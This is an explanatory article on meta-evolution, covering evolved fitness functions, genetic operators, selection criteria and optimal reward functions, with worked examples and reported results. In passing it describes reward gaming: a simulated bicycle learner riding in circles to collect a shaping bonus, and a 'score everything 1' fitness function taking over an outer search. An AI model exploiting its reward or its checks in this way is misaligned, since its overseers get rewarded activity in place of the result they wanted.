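# Evolving the fitness function: the history of meta-evolution and why its results often disappoint

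## What it means to evolve a fitness function

Meta-evolution uses one evolutionary search to design part of another, or part of a program that learns. An ordinary evolutionary search improves candidate solutions by scoring them with a formula, called the fitness function, that a person writes. A second search can evolve this function by proposing formulas and keeping the ones that lead the first search to better solutions. Meta-evolution goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. Researchers have since tried it on simulated robots, programs that play video games and, in 2026, agents built from language models. The gains have often been small or short-lived, or have taken a lot of resources to achieve, and researchers do not agree on why.

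### The genetic algorithm

The best-known evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland first described in the 1960s. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and builds the next population by copying and varying the better ones. The candidates are usually strings of 0s and 1s. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1995) gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits encode a route. A route scores higher the closer it brings the robot to the exit.

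A smaller problem is enough to show the mechanics. Let the goal be a string of eight 1s, let the fitness function count the 1s, and start with four random strings:

| String | Fitness | Chance of selection on each draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10110111 | 6 | 6 in 15 |
| 11010010 | 4 | 4 in 15 |
| 00101101 | 4 | 4 in 15 |
| 00010000 | 1 | 1 in 15 |

Selection draws two parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. Suppose it draws the top two strings. Crossover then cuts both at the same random place and swaps the tails. A cut after the second bit turns 10|110111 and 11|010010 into 11110111, which scores 7, and 10010010, which scores 3. Finally, mutation flips each bit with a very small probability, say one in a thousand. If it flipped the fifth bit of the better child, the problem would be solved. The algorithm keeps producing children until it has a full new population, then discards the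 old one and scores the new one. Each round is a generation, and Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more. Because chance enters at every step, two runs on the same problem usually differ, so researchers report averages over many runs.

The goal enters this procedure only through the fitness function. If that function counted 0s, the same procedure would produce 00000000. A weak fitness function therefore limits everything the procedure produces. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, reviewed attempts to evolve controllers for real robots and concluded that on complex tasks the fitness function often limits the quality of the controller. The usual symptom is that scores plateau because the function can no longer distinguish between the candidates.

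A fitness function can also reflect what we want and still lead the search in the wrong direction. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, evolved controllers for a simulated robot in two mazes and scored each controller by how near the robot finished to the goal. But a robot can stand very near the goal with a wall in between, and every way around the wall begins by moving away from the goal. The search failed in all 500 runs on each maze. A search that ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new solved the easier maze in 322 of 500 runs.

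### A search around the search

If the right score is hard to write down, one can look for it the way one looks for solutions. The candidates in this outer search are fitness functions. To judge one of them, call it $f$, the outer search runs an entire inner search with $f$ doing the scoring, takes the solution that comes out, and measures that solution with a separate yardstick, the outer score $U$. The aim is to find

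$$f^{*} = \arg\max_{f \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(S(f))\,\big]$$

where $S(f)$ is the solution that the inner search finds when $f$ guides it, and $F$ is the set of fitness functions that the outer search is able to express. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that varies between runs: the random starting population, the mutations and, where there are several tasks, the choice of task. In practice the outer search can only estimate that average by repeating the inner search several times, as *BiERL* (2023), a two-level system for evolving learners, does.

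If the inner search always found the candidate with the highest score, no fitness function could beat $f = U$, and the outer search would be pointless. But real inner searches run out of generations and get stuck at local optima, so $f^{*}$, the fitness function that best guides the search, may differ from $U$, which measures the quality of its result. Any gain from meta-evolving a fitness function comes from this difference.

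In *Selecting for Selection*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) built an almost literal version of the formula. Their inner search is a genetic algorithm on 16-bit strings, and their $f$ is a small neural network. The network's inputs include a string's true fitness on the task, its age and its novelty (how much it differs from its nearest neighbours), and its output is a single number. In each generation, every string produces a mutated child, which is compared with a random member of the population, and the one with the higher number survives. The outer score is the average true fitness of the final population. At each outer step, the program makes 20 randomly altered copies of the network, runs a full inner search with each, and shifts the network towards the copies that did well. The program takes 10,000 outer steps, for a total of 200,000 inner searches.

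One of their test problems is designed to trap a search short of the best solution. It awards points when neighbouring bits match, more points when neighbouring pairs match, and so on up to the two halves of the string, for a maximum of 32. The string 0000000011111111 earns 24. To reach 32, eight bits have to change, and changing any one of them alone lowers the score. Selection by true fitness got stuck on strings like this and finished with an average of 22.0, while the evolved network reached 32.0 by favouring novel strings early in the run and fit ones later. On an easy problem, where each 1 earns two points, both methods reached 32.0, so the outer search brought no improvement. Frans and colleagues trained a separate network for each problem and tested it on fresh starts of the same problem. The experiment therefore shows that an outer search can find a good criterion for a kind of task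 used in its training, but it didn't test unfamiliar tasks.

These inner searches could run on a laptop in a few hours, but inner searches often need more computation. *Biomaker CA* (2023), which simulates artificial biomes, ran 32 simulations of 1,000 steps each for every outer step. It used a population of 32 because of the computation required, and stopped after 30 outer steps, a total of 960 simulations.

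### Selection criteria, rewards and learning rules

The formula is much the same whichever part of the inner process the outer search can change, and writers use "meta-evolution" for evolving any of several parts.

In the 16-bit experiments the part was the criterion by which an evolutionary search selects. Such a criterion applies to a whole candidate, and its only effect is on which candidates survive or leave offspring. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, work close by. In their system a language model rewrites programs, a fixed evaluator scores them, and the outer loop revises the strategy for choosing which earlier programs to build on and what kind of change to request. One choice reveals little about a strategy, so EvoX leaves each in charge for a window of $W$ steps and then gives it the score

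$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best program scores before and after. The logarithm gives extra credit for progress from an already high score, where progress is harder.

A reward function does a different job. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error within a single lifetime, and it tells the learner moment by moment how good its situation or action is. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward as the one whose pursuit yields the highest expected fitness, and they keep reward and fitness strictly apart. In one of their simulations an agent gains fitness only for time spent not hungry. The best reward function also penalised thirst, although water adds nothing to fitness directly, because a thirsty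 agent is unable to eat. (Singh and colleagues tried all 3,240 reward functions in their set, so theirs was an exhaustive outer search and not an evolutionary one. The nesting is the same.)

The remaining candidate for evolution is the learning rule, the formula by which experience changes the learner. The agents in that simulation used a standard one called Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

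Here $Q(s,a)$ is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward it has just received, and $s'$ is the situation it is now in. The number $\alpha$ sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Evolving the reward changes where $r$ comes from, while evolving the learning rule replaces the formula itself with another. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) describes research on evolving learning rules as keeping the overall goal of long-term reward while learning how to learn.

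Adjusting $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ is tuning, an older and more modest practice. *Investigating the Parameter Space of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) describes an early outer genetic algorithm whose candidates consisted of three whole numbers, with about 8,000 possible combinations. Another outer algorithm evolved the population size and the rates of crossover and mutation, and scored each setting by the best solution the inner run found. Tuning can make a search faster or more reliable, but it doesn't change which candidate counts as better, what the learner is rewarded for, or the form of the update.

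Evolving a fitness function differs from tuning because it changes how individuals are selected, whether what evolves is a whole function or a few numbers. *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* (2012) evolves a whole function, but that function sets a string's mutation rate according to its fitness and leaves selection unchanged. Sipper and colleagues evolved objective functions that consisted of just two numbers, a weight on closeness to the goal and a weight on novelty, and these determined which robots had descendants.

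### The function that rewards everything

Everything so far has relied on an outer score that measures solutions. A toy case shows what goes wrong without one. The solutions are again strings of eight bits, and the outer search has only two fitness functions to compare, both of which must return a value between 0 and 1. The first returns the share of 1s in the string, and the second returns 1 for every string.

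Suppose the outer search ranks the two fitness functions by the average score each gives its final population of strings. "Everything scores 1" has a perfect average from the start. The share of 1s begins at about a half and climbs, but it can at best tie, and only while no mutation has turned a 1 into a 0 in any string. So the outer search copies "everything scores 1", which soon takes over its population. The reported scores are then perfect, but the strings are as random as they were at the start, because selection can't favor any string when all of them score the same. Removing the upper limit on scores makes the problem worse, since "everything scores a million" then beats "everything scores 1".

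Suppose the outer search ignores those scores and instead counts the 1s in the strings that each inner search delivers. If the fitness function scores every string 1, mutation turns 0s into 1s about as often as the reverse, crossover only reshuffles existing bits, and the average stays near four 1s out of eight. Using the share of 1s as the fitness function raises the average close to eight, so that function wins easily. Frans and colleagues ran a very similar comparison on their easy 16-bit problem. Selection by true fitness finished at 32.0 out of 32. Selection by a random number, which exerts no more pressure than a constant, finished at 16.1, about what unevolved random strings would score.

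A shortcut is to judge a fitness function by how well its scores agree with the goal, instead of running a search with it and inspecting the results. Sipper and colleagues ranked objective functions by the correlation between their scores and the robots' actual distance from the goal, and the robots went back to getting stuck behind walls. This was to be expected, because the function that agrees best with distance to the goal is that distance itself, which had already failed as a score.

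Sipper and colleagues then stopped measuring the quality of the objective functions and rewarded them for differing from one another. Each robot received the highest score that any function in the population gave it. This version solved the two mazes in 328 and 17 runs out of 500, while a single fixed function with equal weights solved them in 307 and 17. The functions behind the successful runs had average weights above 0.8 for closeness and nearly 1 for novelty, out of a maximum of 1. The researchers interpreted this as evolution balancing the two. A simpler explanation is that only the highest score counted, and functions with larger weights give higher scores whether or not they guide the robot any better.

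More recent systems tend to include the outside measure from the start. *FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) evolves the written instructions that a language-model agent follows when it improves other agents. It scores a set of instructions only through the agents that result from using it. The goal and the rules of evaluation serve as an anchor, meaning a check that the system cannot change.

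### The dispute over weak results

Researchers disagree about why meta-evolution so often disappoints. Some blame a shortage of computing power and variety. As a precedent, Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, attribute the obscurity of the whole field in its first three decades largely to weak computers. Frans and colleagues suggest more varied tasks as the way to find criteria that generalise. Others point to noise and the amount of computation required. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used 1,560 training runs to search over reward functions, and the three best candidates from the main search method all scored lower when retested on fresh runs. Short-sighted selection may also be a cause. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) reports that a popular outer search method is greedy and fails to select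 for benefits that arrive late. Still others blame the lack of an outside check, which allows a fitness function that gives everything a score of 1 to win.

Which of these explanations is right affects whether more computation would help. More computation would allow a search to use more tasks and to average out the noise over more repeated runs. But without an outside check, the search would only arrive sooner at a fitness function that gives everything a score of 1.

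## The case for letting evolution redesign its own selection criteria and operators

Every evolutionary search relies on decisions that it cannot revise. A person decides how candidates mutate, how two parents combine and which candidates survive, and a poor decision hampers every generation. Supporters of meta-evolution conclude that these parts should be open to improvement, just as the solutions are. But somebody also designed the procedure that improves them, so by the same reasoning it should be open to improvement too.

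### From tuned settings to stacked levels

Grefenstette (1986), in *Optimization of Control Parameters for Genetic Algorithms*, used one genetic algorithm to find settings that made another efficient on a set of numerical problems. Grefenstette then checked the results on a different kind of problem, image alignment, and concluded that genetic algorithms work both for solving problems and for tuning other genetic algorithms. Other people went on to use the settings without repeating the search. A Georgia Tech guide lists them under Grefenstette's name: a population of 30, a crossover rate of 0.9 and a mutation rate of 0.01 per bit. The guide describes them as the second most popular set, typically chosen when scoring a candidate takes a lot of computation.

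No choice of these numbers changes what crossover does to two parents. Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this limit in 1986, while using genetic programming (evolving programs with a genetic algorithm) in the language Prolog. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, recalled wanting to improve on the algorithm's "trivial mutation and crossover strategies".

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms can capture learning, because different situations call for different strategies. A system should therefore work on both solving each problem and getting better at finding solutions. Schmidhuber wanted the methods of improvement to improve as well. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes the design as genetic programming applied to itself.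 One level evolves programs that solve a task, the level above evolves methods for producing such programs, and further levels evolve methods for producing the methods. If every level judges its candidates by full runs of the level below, each added level multiplies the computation required.

Schmidhuber's thesis also proposed learning mechanisms that operate on themselves. It drew partly on EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. To test the idea, Schmidhuber built a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to become organised. By Schmidhuber's own account, the few results showed no concrete cases of self-reference, the available computers were clearly too weak, and the thesis was more an inspiration than a practical guide. The thesis therefore gave no evidence that the stack of levels it specified helps.

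By January 1995, when Schmidhuber revised the 1994 report, the objections covered evolutionary algorithms in general. Random mutation and crossover are "dumb" strategies, Schmidhuber wrote, because they never adapt. Earlier learning methods also assumed that a learner could repeat its trials exactly, and their scores left out the computing time that learning itself takes. Schmidhuber proposed a single program that runs once, from "birth" to "death", and picks its instructions at random according to a table of probabilities. Some of the instructions change the table, including the probabilities of making further changes. A fixed supervisor undoes every change that fails to speed up the intake of reward. If $R(t)$ is the total reward by time $t$, and the surviving changes began at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$, the supervisor keeps them only while

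$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

That is, the program must have gained reward faster since each surviving change than since the one before it. The time the program spends modifying itself counts too, so each change must also bring enough extra reward to make up for the time spent on it.

In one experiment, the program had to write the correct numbers into 30 variables. After a billion time steps, about half a day on a workstation, it got about 23.7 right on average, compared with 1.4 when self-modification was switched off. In a small maze, self-modification cut the average trip to the goal from 12,637 steps to about 80. Without self-modification, the program had no way to learn and acted at random throughout. The experiments therefore show that the program learned, but not whether it learned better than an ordinary method would have. Schmidhuber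 presented the experiments only as illustrations.

Even this program couldn't modify its supervisor. *Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) describes how automating the search for learning algorithms creates a new dependence on human engineering one level up. Schmidhuber also stated a condition on which the whole argument depends: problems must share regularities for experience with one to improve the search on the next. Almost all conceivable environments lack such regularities, but the ones people care about usually have them.

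### Operators as evolving programs

In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds (2001) added one evolving level above the solutions, made up of the operators that vary them. The solutions are logical expressions, and both solutions and operators are written as trees. An operator receives two solutions, each with one point marked. Its leaves stand for these inputs, and its other nodes move a mark up or down, cut a tree at its mark, or paste one tree into another. Ordinary crossover is a small program in this language that cuts a branch from one parent and pastes it into the other at the mark. The language also allows stranger operators, such as one that pastes a whole tree into itself at the mark, turning A(1, 2) with the 2 marked into A(1, A(1, 2)).

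An operator's score is the average fitness of the children it produces divided by the average fitness of their parents, so an operator that turns parents averaging 10 into children averaging 11 scores 1.1. Most operators that changed anything scored below 1, while an operator that merely copied a parent scored exactly 1. Copying therefore took over the population of operators, much as a function that gives everything a score of 1 takes over a population of fitness functions. Edmonds had to discount operators that had no effect. He also started new operators at 1, averaged the scores over three generations, and ranked the operators to magnify the very small differences between them.

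The first trials still failed because the operators destroyed the variety among the solutions too quickly. To find out why, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 solutions. Average fitness rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved, while the spread of fitness fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The operators equivalent to ordinary crossover lowered fitness by about 2% on average but preserved variety well. A search needs variety to find occasional large improvements, but the operators were scored on their average immediate effect, which does not measure this long-term benefit. Edmonds therefore had to solve the problem by hand, removing three elements from the operator language, including the one that cuts trees.

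With these repairs, Edmonds tested the system on a parity problem, in which an expression built from AND, OR and NOT must report whether an odd number of its four inputs are true. The problem is hard for genetic programming because very few expressions of moderate size solve it. Edmonds ran each method 14 times. The best run with evolving operators found a perfect solution after 28,800 evaluations, including evaluations of the operators, while the best run of ordinary genetic programming needed 55,800. An earlier version of *Meta-Genetic Programming*, based on six runs of each method, reports that the best runs took 1,050 and 2,380 minutes of computing time, respectively.

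The best runs are a poor guide to a typical run, and the two methods also differed in how strongly they selected, so the course of the runs is more informative. With evolving operators, fitness rose almost in a straight line and then stopped improving, while with ordinary genetic programming the improvement slowed but never quite stopped. The evolving operators tended to make solutions ever larger, and when Edmonds limited the depth of the trees, progress ended as soon as the trees reached the limit. Edmonds concluded that the method might suit some difficult problems but is far more brittle than ordinary genetic programming.

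Kantschik, Dittrich and colleagues (1999) had applied the idea to programs represented as graphs, with operators that are also evolving graphs. In both systems, something has to vary the operators. Edmonds used ten fixed operators, nine that performed crossover and one that copied. He also sketched systems in which populations of operators act on other populations of operators or on themselves. He doubted that the same operators would be best for varying both solutions and operators, and he expected more levels to make the brittleness worse.

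### Criteria that change during the search

Other researchers have let the selection criterion itself evolve. In *Evolving Fitness Functions for Mating Selection*, Machado and Leitão (2011) used evolution to try to pack between 2 and 24 equal circles into the smallest possible square. Each candidate consisted of the circles' positions and its own function for judging mates. The algorithm chose a first parent by the quality of its packing, drew five potential mates at random, and used the parent's function to choose one. The function's inputs were how well a potential mate packed its first two circles, its first three, and so on. These partial results can be useful because the best packing of seven circles, for example, contains the best packing of four but not of five or six.

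This design needs no separate outer search. A candidate can become a first parent only through the quality of its packing, so a mating function spreads by helping to produce good packings. A function that scored every mate the same would amount to choosing mates at random, which Machado and Leitão also tested. They tried two kinds of evolving function, a sum in which only the weights evolved and an arithmetic expression that could take any form. For each number of circles, they ran every method 30 times, with 100 candidates and 5,000 generations per run. The table gives the average side length of the square for four of the circle counts, where smaller is better.

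| Circles | Best known | Standard algorithm | Random mate | Evolved weights | Evolved expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.00 | 6.52 | 6.49 | 6.54 | 6.52 |
| 15 | 7.86 | 8.33 | 8.42 | 8.43 | 8.26 |
| 20 | 8.98 | 9.72 | 10.28 | 9.76 | 9.60 |
| 24 | 9.86 | 10.77 | 11.84 | 10.82 | 10.80 |

The evolved expressions had a better average than the standard algorithm for 18 of the 23 sizes, and the difference was statistically significant for 13. With 15 or 20 circles, they closed about a sixth of the gap between the standard algorithm and the optimum. With 22, 23 or 24 circles, they did slightly worse than the standard algorithm. Random mates also beat the standard algorithm for most sizes up to 12 circles, so some of the gain on small problems may come simply from weaker selection. Weaker selection can't explain the gains from 13 to 21 circles, where random mates did worse than the standard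 algorithm.

The evolved weights produced only two significant improvements. Machado and Leitão had designed the weighted sum around their knowledge of the problem, and with the right weights it could have reproduced the standard criterion exactly. They suggest that the best way to choose a mate may have changed during a run and that the evolving expressions tracked this change faster, or that the useful functions were not weighted sums. They could not work out what the successful expressions were doing. This is about the best case for letting evolution design its own selection criteria, because it found criteria that the researchers would probably not have written and needed little extra computation to do so.

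*Evolving Dynamic Fitness Measures for Genetic Programming* (Ragalo, 2018) starts from the idea that different stages of a search need different criteria. Researchers had already invented many fitness measures for genetic programming, some to escape local optima and others to keep programs short, but a review of them found none that was best for every problem. Ragalo used a genetic algorithm to evolve a sequence specifying which measure to apply in each generation, and separately used genetic programming to evolve a formula that combined the measures. Both outperformed standard genetic programming. The formulas did better than the sequences, which Ragalo attributes to their ability to reward exploration and progress towards the goal in the same generation. The evolved criteria also worked on problems other than the ones used to derive them, so one can evolve a criterion on easy problems,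 where the inner searches take little computation, and apply it to harder ones.

Ragalo found that the evolved criteria favoured exploration in early generations and exploitation of the best candidates later. The neural networks that Frans and colleagues evolved in 2021 showed the same pattern. Besides problems with easy and deceptive scores, they tested one in which every 16-bit string had a random score and all the scores changed for each new run. A network could not memorise good strings, and a string's score did not help predict the scores of similar strings. Selection by the evolved network reached an average of 31.65 out of 32, compared with 22.65 for selection by true fitness and 2.23 for selection by novelty alone. At the start of a run, the network's output had a correlation of 0.92 with novelty. By generation 1,000, its correlation with true fitness was 0.90 and its correlation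 with novelty was negative.

But exploring first and exploiting later is also a schedule that a person could write in a few lines. Frans and colleagues compared their networks with true fitness, novelty, fitness up to a ceiling, and random numbers, none of which shifts from exploration to exploitation on a schedule. Comparing them with a hand-written switch from novelty to fitness would have been a harder test. The problem was also small. With 50 children in each of 2,000 generations, a run scores 100,000 strings, but only 65,536 different strings exist. The experiments make a good case for changing the criteria during a search, but a weaker case for using evolution to find them.

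### An agent that runs its own search

FreeEvolve, the system from October 2026 that evolves an agent's written instructions, lets evolution change much more of the inner search. The candidates in that search are versions of a target agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the prompts and code around it. A coding agent, Claude Code, edits the prompts and code and decides which tasks to test a version on, how often to repeat a noisy test, which versions to keep and when to stop. The evolving instructions guide these decisions. Another copy of the coding agent edits the instructions, runs complete inner searches that follow them, reads the scores and logs, and edits them again. Schmidhuber's complaint about dumb mutation does not apply, because each change comes from a model that has read how earlier attempts went wrong.

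The initial instructions covered little more than trusting the evaluation, keeping evidence, building on the best version and using all the available time. The evolved instructions describe an experimental method: establish a baseline, diagnose the failures, allow for noise, and run small tests before large ones. The freedom to choose tests helped on a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where the resulting agent scored 47.1%, compared with 39.1% when Kong and colleagues forced every evaluation to use the full set of tasks.

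They compared FreeEvolve with two systems with human-designed search loops, GEPA and OpenEvolve, and two that also evolve part of their own procedure, EvoX and HyperAgents. The four benchmarks cover banking conversations (τ³-bench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), interactive games (ARC-AGI-3) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1). The table shows average scores on held-out tasks, in per cent.

| System | τ³-bench | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
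|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 33.3 | 55.4 | 61.0 | 80.9 |
| GEPA | 35.6 | 58.0 | 65.8 | 84.7 |
| OpenEvolve | 35.6 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 82.5 |
| EvoX | 36.8 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 82.0 |
| HyperAgents | 36.8 | 59.6 | 72.1 | 82.5 |
| FreeEvolve | 51.7 | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 |

FreeEvolve leads clearly on three of the benchmarks and trails GEPA on the fourth, but the systems had unequal budgets. FreeEvolve had 24 hours and could run up to five inner searches at once, while the other systems ran until they had gone five rounds without improvement, which took between 7 and 36 hours. Kong and colleagues also ran each search only once and then tested the resulting agent three times, so it is unclear how much results vary from one search to the next. τ³-bench had only 29 held-out conversations, so FreeEvolve's 18-point gain there amounts to about five conversations.

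A fairer test freezes the evolved instructions, starts again from the original agent, and gives every set of instructions the same budget. In this test, the initial instructions improved the agent by an average of 0.6 points across the four benchmarks, and the evolved ones added another 6.9. When a language model rewrote the initial instructions without seeing any results, the rewrite added only about 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from experience rather than better wording. The evolved instructions still beat GEPA and OpenEvolve on three benchmarks, with 47.1%, 59.8% and 70.3%, but EvoX did better on the grid puzzles and HyperAgents did better on the games. Part of FreeEvolve's lead in the main comparison must therefore come from the long outer search.

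Instructions evolved on one benchmark often helped on another. Instructions evolved on the banking conversations raised the grid puzzle score from 56.5% to 64.3%, more than those evolved on the puzzles themselves did, but they lowered the command-line score from 81.4% to 76.5%. When the outer search used both the conversations and the command-line tasks, the instructions it produced improved the average on all four benchmarks.

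The model that makes the improvements also has to be capable enough. When Kong and colleagues used the small model Haiku 4.5 in this role on τ³-bench, the score on the tasks available to the search rose from 35.0% to 52.2%, but the score on held-out conversations fell from 33.3% to 32.2%.

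## The case for evolving the rewards a learner pursues

A designer can reward a learner for exactly the right thing and still get poor results, because the learner runs out of time, can't see what it needs, or plans badly. A different reward might lead the same learner to do more of what the designer wanted, and a search could find that reward. Of the arguments for meta-evolution, this one has the clearest theory behind it, and the theory also predicts when evolving a reward should not help.

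### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, start from a learner $A$, a set $R_A$ of reward functions that it could use, and a distribution $P$ of environments that it might face. A fitness function $F$ scores the history $h$ of a whole lifetime, for instance by counting meals. The optimal reward function is

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E \rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

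This is the same nested search that evolves fitness functions, except that the inner search is a lifetime of learning in which the learner pursues only $r$, and the outer score is $F$, averaged over many lifetimes and environments.

Singh and colleagues require the set $R_A$ to include the reward based directly on fitness. The optimal reward is the best in that set, so it can't do worse than the direct one. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that this guarantee disappears if the search leaves the direct reward out. Even with it included, the gain may be small or zero, and a search relying on a limited number of noisy runs may pick the wrong reward.

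Sorg's own contribution is to explain where a gain can come from. Another reward can beat the direct one only when the learner lacks enough time, a full view of a stable world or a sound learning method, just as an evolved fitness function can beat the outer score only because real searches are imperfect. The best reward therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as the designer's goal.

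Sorg demonstrates this with a grid of 36 squares that has endless worms in one corner and endless fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 points to the designer and a fish is worth 1. Worms are easy to eat, but to get a fish the learner has to pick up a worm, carry it around barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. A Q-learning agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length.

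In lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward therefore strongly favored eating worms and penalized eating fish, although the designer valued fish above worms. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favored fish and penalized worms, so that easy meals would not distract the agent. Sorg compared these rewards with the designer's points, after adding whatever constant to those points worked best. Agents trained on the designer's points turned to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. In longer lifetimes, agents trained on the optimal reward still scored about 450 points higher, but below 26,000 steps their advantage was small.

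A reward that suits one learner can therefore harm a better one. A penalty for eating fish helps an agent that lives for 20,000 steps, but an agent that lives for 50,000 would do badly with it. More random exploration made fishing harder to learn, so agents had to live longer for it to be worthwhile. Anyone who improves the learner may have to search for its reward again.

### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

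Designers had long added extra rewards by hand, and had learned to be careful with them. Sorg recounts an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small extra reward for moving toward it. There was no matching penalty for moving away, so the program rode in circles and collected the extra reward repeatedly.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the learner for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

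$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A bicycle that moves towards the goal gains potential, and one that moves away has to pay it back. The payments along any endless path add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. (This assumes that potentials have some upper and lower limit.) The total depends only on where the learner starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions. Whichever policy was best before is still best.

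Evolution can search among shaping rewards too. Stefan Elfwing and colleagues did so in 2008 and improved a learner's performance while keeping this protection. But the protection covers only the policy that would be best for a learner able to find it. In Sorg's grid, fishing remains the best policy under any shaping reward, even for an agent that will die soon after learning to fish. Eric Wiewiora showed that, for many learners, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Experience gradually overwrites those estimates, so the effect of shaping wears off.

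An optimal reward can permanently change the learner's behaviour. This helps when the learner can never reach the best policy, but it also removes the protection against a learner riding in circles to collect reward. Selection on the outer score then has to eliminate rewards that produce a lot of rewarded activity but little fitness.

### Boxes

The Boxes experiment by Singh and colleagues shows this effect of the outer score. Barriers with gaps divide a 6-by-6 grid into four rooms. Two boxes sit in different corners of the grid, giving six possible layouts, and the layout stays the same for the agent's whole life. The agent can move, open a box, and eat.

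A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent must eat immediately after opening it. Eating satisfies the agent's hunger for one step. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step, and closing restocks it. The agent's fitness is the number of times it eats.

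The agent learns by Q-learning. Its reward can depend on whether it is hungry and on the state of each box, which together have seven possible combinations, but not on where it is. Singh and colleagues chose several values between −1 and 1 for each combination, which gave 54,000 reward functions, and tested them all with various settings for the learning rate and exploration. Because this search was exhaustive, like their earlier one over 3,240 rewards, it can show that a better reward exists but not that evolution would find it.

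They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and the boxes supply food throughout. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food in the first half, so nothing the agent does in that time can raise its fitness directly. The table compares the best reward function in each condition with the best one that rewards only eating.

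| Agent's situation | Constant: best reward | Constant: meals only | Step: best reward | Step: meals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
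| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward gives a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 just for having opened a box. In the step condition, opening a box only reduces the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01, but that is enough to make opening one attractive. Both rewards also give more for a meal when the other box is open too. This encourages the agent to run back and forth between the boxes, which on average takes fewer than the ten steps a box takes to close by itself. Agents rewarded only for meals mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

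Averaged over 200 sampled environments, the best reward led to more meals than rewarding meals directly, in both conditions. In the step condition, agents given the best reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned the way to both boxes and began eating at nearly their full rate, while the agents rewarded for meals still had to learn to open boxes.

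The best reward beat the most obvious reward for meals, which gives something for a meal and zero otherwise, by a wide margin. But part of that margin has nothing to do with boxes. An agent's estimates start near zero, so a small penalty for every hungry step makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores more. A designer could add this penalty without searching over box states. The meals-only rewards in the table already include it, so they are the fairer comparison, and the best reward's lead over them was smaller.

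The best reward also contains knowledge that a single agent couldn't have. The search evaluated rewards over complete lifetimes, including the second half of the step condition, so it favored rewards for opening boxes because food would later appear in them. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against using rewards this way. They say a reward should convey what the designer wants, not how to get it. Singh and colleagues agree that this is good advice for people who write rewards by intuition, but argue that researchers running an extensive search can safely ignore it, because the search checks every reward against the real goal.

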